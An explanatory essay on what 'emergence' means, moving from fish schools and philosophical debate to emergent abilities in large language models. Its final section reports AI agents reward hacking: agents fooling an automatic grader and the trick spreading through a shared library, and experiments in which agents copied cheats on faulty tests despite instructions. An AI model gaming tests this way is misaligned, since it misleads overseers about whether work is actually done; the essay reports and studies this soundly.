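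*Transition from simple to complex contagion in collective decision-making* describes a model in which a fish responds when a large enough fraction of its neighbours have responded. A review, *On the integration of collective motion and temporal synchrony in animal collectives*, describes a study with matching results, in which the fish at the front and sides of the school had the most influence on others. These fish were also the easiest to influence, because they had few neighbours but were strongly connected to them.

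So for a wave of alarm, you can sometimes say that the school turned because of fish number 8. It also matters that number 8 was at the edge, since the same startle from a fish in the middle would have been less likely to spread. For ordinary swimming, Farnam Street is closer to the truth, because the fish continually adjust to one another and no single fish is especially responsible for the school's movement. Even there, researchers make progress by measuring how one fish affects another. They don't yet understand how a fish combines information from several neighbours at once, according to *Computational and robotic modeling reveal parsimonious combinations of interactions between individuals*.

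### What the word can tell you

Some people think Yudkowsky was too harsh. In *The Reality of Emergence*, the pseudonymous LessWrong member DragonGod (2017) replied that to call a property emergent is to make a claim that could be false, namely that the system has the property and its components don't have it to any degree. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, individual neurons are not even slightly conscious. Mass is not emergent, because particles have it too. DragonGod compared the word to "recursive", which describes a procedure that solves a problem by applying itself to other instances of the same problem. Learning that a sorting method is recursive doesn't tell you how to write it, but it rules out many possibilities, which learning that it is "magical" would not.

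This answers the charge that the word excludes nothing, but it excludes much less than "recursive" does. A programmer who hears that a method is recursive learns something about how it works, while someone who hears that consciousness is emergent learns only that the individual parts don't have it. A commenter pointed out that by this definition even the distance between two oranges is emergent, because neither orange has it alone. The same commenter suspected that people defend the modest claim that single neurons aren't conscious but some brains are, and then assume the bolder claim that consciousness will appear if you connect enough neurons. Another commenter doubted that anyone believes the bolder claim.

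The word is more useful when it rules out someone in charge. Reynolds remarked that a flock gives a strong impression of central control. Someone who believes a lead bird directs the flock should expect confusion if a hawk takes that bird, while someone who thinks the flock organises itself should expect it to carry on. Yudkowsky asked for this kind of difference in expectations. In the same way, calling an eye an emergent result of evolution denies that anyone designed it. But this works only if the listener had a leader or designer in mind, and only if "emergent" means "without one". Farnam Street can't use the word this way, because its examples include the space shuttle, which engineers designed.

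Others use "emergent" to mark a known gap in our understanding. For example, we know a good deal about neurons, and we know that people think, but we can't derive the thinking from the neurons. Lewes used the word in much this way when chemists could not yet explain water. Admitting ignorance isn't mysterious, and it can encourage research. But Yudkowsky's main point still holds, because a label for something unexplained is not an explanation. The label also describes our knowledge more than the thing itself. In his online notes, also called *Emergent Properties*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi observes that we can never establish that a property is impossible to deduce from the parts and their relations, only that we have failed to deduce it so far.

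Shalizi calls himself a reductionist, and he offers what I think is the best defence of the word, which relies on coarse-graining.

Coarse-graining means replacing many small details with a few larger-scale quantities that still predict what happens. A cubic centimetre of water contains about 3 × 10²² molecules, and describing each one's position and velocity would take six numbers. An engineer calculating how water flows through a pipe ignores these numbers and uses density, pressure, average velocity and viscosity, a measure of how thick the liquid is. The same equations work for oil, whose molecules are quite different, once the engineer changes the density and viscosity.

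Shalizi turns this into a definition. One set of variables, A, emerges from another set, B, if it meets two conditions:

- A is a function of B, so that once you know all the details, you also know the large-scale quantities.
- A can be predicted more efficiently than B. Roughly, you get more information about the future for each bit of information you have to keep about the past.

He proved that the large-scale description of a simple gas, in terms of quantities such as temperature and pressure, meets both conditions.

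Plenty of quantities fail the second condition. One example is the sum of the digits on the number plates of all the cars on a mile of motorway. It depends entirely on the cars, so it meets the first condition, but knowing it now barely helps you predict what it will be in ten minutes unless you track individual cars. The number of cars per mile and their average speed are far better guides to what the traffic will do. Polarisation and rotation are similarly useful for the simulated fish. At the setting where the group can either circle or swim in parallel, you can tell from those two numbers which it is doing, and so what it will probably do next, without a list of a hundred positions and headings.

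This answers Yudkowsky, because it is a claim that can turn out to be false. For instance, the equations for water stop working in a channel only a few molecules wide. But the claim has content only once somebody names the large-scale quantities and shows how well they predict. By then they have supplied the specific model that Yudkowsky asked for, so his exception already covers the claim.

*Emergence Spirals* (2025), a later reply on LessWrong, mostly avoids the original question by redefining emergence as a cycle. In this cycle, some friction disturbs a stable system, the system settles into a new balance, and that balance becomes the base for something else, as roads made mass food transport possible. By this definition, the heat and noise of traffic are not emergent. The post argues that the label connects an unfamiliar thing to a structure we already recognise. One commenter objected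 that giving a new concept the old name doesn't answer the criticism of the old concept. The post's author replied that criticism should lead people to refine an idea instead of discarding it. That is reasonable, but a better definition in 2025 can't show that people were using the word well in 2007.

Whether people were misusing the word is partly a factual question, and Yudkowsky did not name anyone who was. The same commenter searched the web for "the power of emergence" and soon found an interview in which Steven Johnson, who wrote a popular book on the subject, called emergence "something magical". Johnson probably meant this figuratively, and a search for that phrase will tend to find enthusiasts. Farnam Street's essay is better evidence for Yudkowsky, because it says readers can't trace an emergent result to its causes, yet it traces one for them.

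### Does it follow that you should mix things up?

Emergence implies that a combination may do something its components don't, but not that you will like the result. It therefore doesn't justify Farnam Street's conclusion that you should "mix it up and see what happens".

Bank runs are emergent too. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so it can't repay everyone at once. If you expect other customers to withdraw their money, it makes sense to get yours out first. When everyone reasons this way, a bank that could have survived may fail. In a crowd crush, people at the back keep moving forward because they can't see that those at the front have nowhere to go. Emergent behavior caused milder trouble for Reynolds, who enjoyed the "unexpected, pleasant surprises" of his simulated flocks, but enjoyed them less when a deadline was close and the birds didn't go where he wanted.

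The advice depends on being able to stop. Suppose a new combination is equally likely to gain you 10 or lose you 10, so committing to it gains you nothing on average. If you can try it first for a loss of 1, and drop it if it goes badly, you gain 10 half the time and lose 1 every time, for an average gain of 4. This usually applies to learning a skill or meeting new people, where the worst likely outcome is a wasted evening, but not to mixing medicines or joining a packed crowd.

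To prevent a bad result, you need to know the mechanism that produces it. Governments insure deposits so that customers have less reason to rush to withdraw their money when others do. That policy comes from understanding why bank runs happen, which calling them emergent doesn't explain.

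## What does it mean to call an AI system's behaviour emergent?

AI researchers use "emergent" in at least four ways. Some mean that an ability appears suddenly as models get bigger. Some mean that nobody trained the system for the ability. Others mean that the system has formed an internal model of something it was never shown, such as the board in a board game. AI agents are models that can use tools and take a series of actions on their own, and people who run many of them together use the word for things the group does that a lone agent wouldn't. Evidence about one of these meanings is often weak evidence about the others, but people on both sides of the debate have mixed them up.

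### Sudden jumps

A large language model is a network of simple computing units called artificial neurons. It produces text by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how strongly the units affect one another. As developers used larger models, more training data and more computing power, the average error in predicting text fell smoothly, but scores on particular tasks did not always improve as smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of three-digit addition by GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI introduced in 2020. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right. The model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%.

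In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger ones do, which became the usual definition in machine learning. They added that nobody could have foreseen such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models. One of their examples, the Word in Context test, shows how experts could misjudge the effect of scale. In this test, a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be to blame. But Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, beat guessing once it reached 540 billion parameters.

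Wei and colleagues traced their idea to Anderson's *More Is Different*, through an essay by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt. But they compared a large model with a smaller one that isn't part of it, whereas Anderson compared a whole with its parts. Anderson's account also doesn't require a sudden jump, since the molecules in his series change gradually, and McKenzie doesn't treat a jump as essential either.

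### How scoring can produce a jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers marked the answers. Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability *p*, independently of the others. It then gets the whole answer right with probability *p*¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
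|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises from 50% to 80% has improved a lot, but a researcher who counts only perfect ten-token answers will hardly notice. When per-token accuracy then rises from 80% to 99%, the share of perfect answers goes from 11% to 90%.

GPT-3's improvement at addition looks less dramatic when we count individual digits. If we assume that every answer has three digits and that errors are independent, then scores of 1%, 8% and 80% on whole answers correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits being correct. The largest model also had 13 times as many parameters as the next largest. Errors in addition are not independent, since one forgotten carry can spoil several digits. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged this, but used the assumption because the results still resembled the published curves.

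They then tested the idea on GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they marked whole answers, the models' ability to produce longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. When they marked the same outputs by how many tokens needed correcting, their performance improved smoothly. Using many more test questions, they also found that even the smallest models got whole answers right more often than chance.

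Schaeffer and colleagues next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under just two scoring methods, both all-or-nothing. One gives a mark only for an exact match, and the other only when the model gives the correct option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under a score based on how much probability the model gave the right option. They also created jumps where nobody had reported any. Some small image networks got steadily better at reproducing pictures as their size increased, but the ability seemed to appear suddenly when the researchers counted only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff.

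This explains how steady progress can look like a jump, but the jump may still matter to users. If a model adds up an invoice and gets one digit wrong, the total is useless. In their 2025 survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (since revised), Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci point out that 4237 + 5487 is 9724, so an answer of 2724 needs only one correction but is out by 7,000. The total can become reliable quickly even if the underlying skill improves slowly. Because that skill improves smoothly, a developer may be able to predict the jump by measuring the per-token probability in small models, extending the trend and raising the result to the tenth power.

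Schaeffer went further when he told Stanford HAI, his university's institute for AI, that there was no evidence that "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". His experiments compared models with other models, so they don't show that a model can do only what its individual neurons can do. A model can do more, since no single neuron can add up an invoice. The paper makes a more cautious claim and says that language models may still have emergent abilities.

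### Jumps that survive better scoring

Some jumps in performance remain when researchers use smoother scores. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, tested models of three sizes repeatedly during training. Performance on two broad sets of exam questions stayed near chance until the model's average error in predicting text fell below a threshold, after which performance improved. The probability the model assigned to the right answer showed the same turning point.

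But low prediction error doesn't guarantee the ability. Berti and colleagues describe an experiment by Elhady and others, who continued training one model on Basque, with and without some English mixed in. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the one also trained on English improved sharply on Basque multiple-choice questions. Training without English had destroyed most of the model's ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

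*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests why both sides may have been partly right. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained at least 200 small networks of each size on tasks such as counting, changing only the random numbers that training started from. Around the critical size, the networks fell into two clusters, one that had learned the task and one that hadn't, even under a continuous score. The share of networks that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains only one network at each size may therefore see a jump where the average over many runs would rise gradually.

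However, averages over many unrelated models can hide jumps. Berti and colleagues cite an analysis by Sun and Wang that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks in two large sets of public models, one of 1,186 and one of 4,569. If different models jump at different sizes, the combined curve will be smooth.

Researchers have become better at predicting when abilities will appear, but mostly for models not much larger than those they have tested. Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task, which made the ability appear at a smaller size, and used the results to predict how large a model must be to have the ability without that training. According to Berti and colleagues, this works for models up to about four times bigger. Gu and colleagues found that one kind of jump occurs because a model has limited capacity. It learns almost nothing from a small, fact-rich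 part of its training data, even if it sees each fact thousands of times, until it is big enough for those facts to be worth the capacity they take up. They used this to predict how often a fact must appear before a model of a given size will learn it.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. It is still unclear which jumps reflect a change in the network's own mechanisms.

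### Abilities nobody trained for

Wei and colleagues gave another reason for calling these abilities unpredictable, which was that developers had not explicitly trained the models for them. The models had learned to predict text, and researchers tested them by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. But "not explicitly trained for" describes what the developers intended more than what the training data contained. Text from the web includes many sums, and a model that can add will predict what comes after "212 + 345 =" better than one that can't.

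How far a model goes beyond its data seems to depend on the task. In a study described by Berti and colleagues, Wang and others compared the outputs of models of different sizes with how often related phrases appeared in their training text. The larger models followed those frequencies more closely than the smaller ones on trivia questions but less closely on school mathematics problems, which suggests that they relied less on memory for the mathematics. Both abilities improve with scale and neither was a specific target of training, so calling them both emergent would hide this difference.

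### What has to change inside the network?

In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) call a network's behaviour emergent only if there is evidence of a new coarse-grained organisation inside it. This means that a small number of internal variables explain what the network does, so researchers can ignore the individual parameters. They don't think a jump in performance or a surprise is enough. A computer program may do nothing useful until its last piece is in place and then work perfectly, and they would not call that emergence.

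They insist on looking inside because they distinguish "knowledge-out" from "knowledge-in" emergence. In knowledge-out emergence, complicated behaviour comes out of simple ingredients. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage when you squeeze it, although it consists of huge numbers of identical silicon and oxygen atoms that follow simple rules and that nobody designed or trained to do this. In a language model, training sets billions of parameters individually, using text that people have already filled with facts and reasoning, so complicated output may only reproduce what was in the text. Knowledge-in emergence is still possible, and their examples include flocks of birds, whose rules evolution shaped, but a network's answers alone can't establish that it has occurred.

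The main example Krakauer and colleagues give is an experiment by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a language model only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could work out from the network's internal activity which pieces were on which squares, and when they altered that activity to represent a different position, the predicted moves changed too. Krakauer and colleagues see this as a possible case of emergence through compression, because the board position captures everything in the earlier moves that matters for the next one. The experiment did not involve any increase in scale. But they note a later claim that the internal board was really a large "bag of heuristics", or separate rules of thumb, which would make it much less compact. They also think there is only weak evidence that the network relies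 on its board to predict moves.

Krakauer and colleagues had criticised an early version of the survey by Berti and colleagues for neglecting this kind of evidence. The revised survey adopts their criterion and describes a candidate that looks better to me. Yang and colleagues studied how language models continue abstract patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first ("cat, spoon, cat"). Some components in the network's early layers turn the words into symbols, roughly A and B. Components in the middle layers predict the next symbol, and later ones turn it back into a word. The researchers could read the symbol from the network's activity with more than 98% accuracy, even for words they hadn't used to develop the reading method. They found this arrangement in three model families, at sizes from 2 to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models, all smaller, lacked a robust version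 of it and did badly at the task. GPT-2 is also older, so size may not be the whole reason, but here a new ability does go with a new internal organisation. Nobody has done this kind of check for most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues catalogued.

The philosopher Vladimír Havlík doesn't think emergence depends on such discoveries. In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the abilities are genuinely emergent, like phenomena in physics and biology, and that the debate about scoring misses the point. When a network learns to recognise cats, the ability belongs to the whole network, not to any one neuron or layer. We understand each neuron's simple arithmetic, but we can't derive the network's abilities from it. Havlík also stresses that networks are so sensitive that changing one parameter by about a ten-billionth at the start of training can affect the result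 as much as starting again with completely different random values.

If novelty is enough for emergence, as it is for McKenzie, then Havlík is right, because no single neuron recognises cats. But by that standard every ability of every network is emergent, including a bad network's tendency to mistake cats for dogs. Sensitivity makes a network's development hard to predict, but it doesn't show that a simpler description of the network exists. It also doesn't make the network's abilities strongly emergent, because once training is over, a computer calculates each output from the parameters step by step, much as it calculates the next generation in the Game of Life. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what the word should mean. I prefer the stricter meaning because it gives researchers something to look for.

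### Emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues also claimed in 2025 that emergent intelligence was "an unproven feature" of language models. They distinguish intelligence from capability. A calculator is capable, but it can't adapt its methods to a new kind of problem. For them, intelligence means using a few compact ideas to solve many problems quickly and with little effort. The inverse square law, for instance, helps physicists understand gravity, electric forces and sound. Krakauer and colleagues expected language models to surpass people at many tasks, and thought the models might be especially useful for problems that need brute force.

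In 2026, AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and some of the results don't look like brute force. Scott Aaronson, in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), describes a proof by OpenAI's AI of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can find approximate solutions to hard problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), thought it highly unlikely that brute force had produced the AI-assisted counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra.

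These results make it much harder to regard the models as vast collections of calculators. They don't settle the question, because Krakauer and colleagues' definition depends on how little a system uses to get its results as well as on the results themselves. A proof can rest on one compact idea even if the system that found it needed an enormous amount of text and electricity. But this requirement is also a weakness in the definition, because a system could outdo every living mathematician in every branch of the subject and still fall short for using too much energy, even though most people would call it intelligent.

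### Cheating that spreads between agents

Groups of agents can develop useful habits that nobody assigned. When the AI company Anthropic had agents search software for security flaws, those that could coordinate built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Groups can also develop bad habits. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes Google DeepMind's account of 100 agents working on 71 open problems. After 57 minutes they had correctly solved 37. Then one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the group's shared library, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to get the other 34 marked as solved.

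We can't learn from an account like this how much the agents influenced one another, since many of them might have found the trick anyway. To find out, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, and recorded each experiment's design and predictions in advance. Reward hacking means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions were not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent could cheat by making its program return the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

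When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of what its teammates had submitted. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours and one planted agent always cheated. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Agents were more likely to have a cheating neighbour in later rounds, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that neighbours caused the cheating.

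The stronger evidence comes from experiments in which Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed one detail of the record. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. So approval made copying much more likely, but seeing code that passed the test was often enough to make agents copy it. Warnings helped most if they came before approval. After a warning from an honest agent in the team chat, 20% of agents copied a cheat with no label, but 82% copied one marked as accepted.

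The experiments also showed that one apparent effect of teamwork came from the team's instructions. In the first round, before the record contained anything to copy, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Lone agents that received the sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68.

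This evidence has limits. About 80% of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, all the tasks were programming problems, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. On the second problem in the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

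A developer who tested the main model only on its own would have found 7% cheating and had no warning of the 94%. But discovering the problem doesn't take a whole team. In several experiments, Vaid gave an agent a prepared record and watched what it did.
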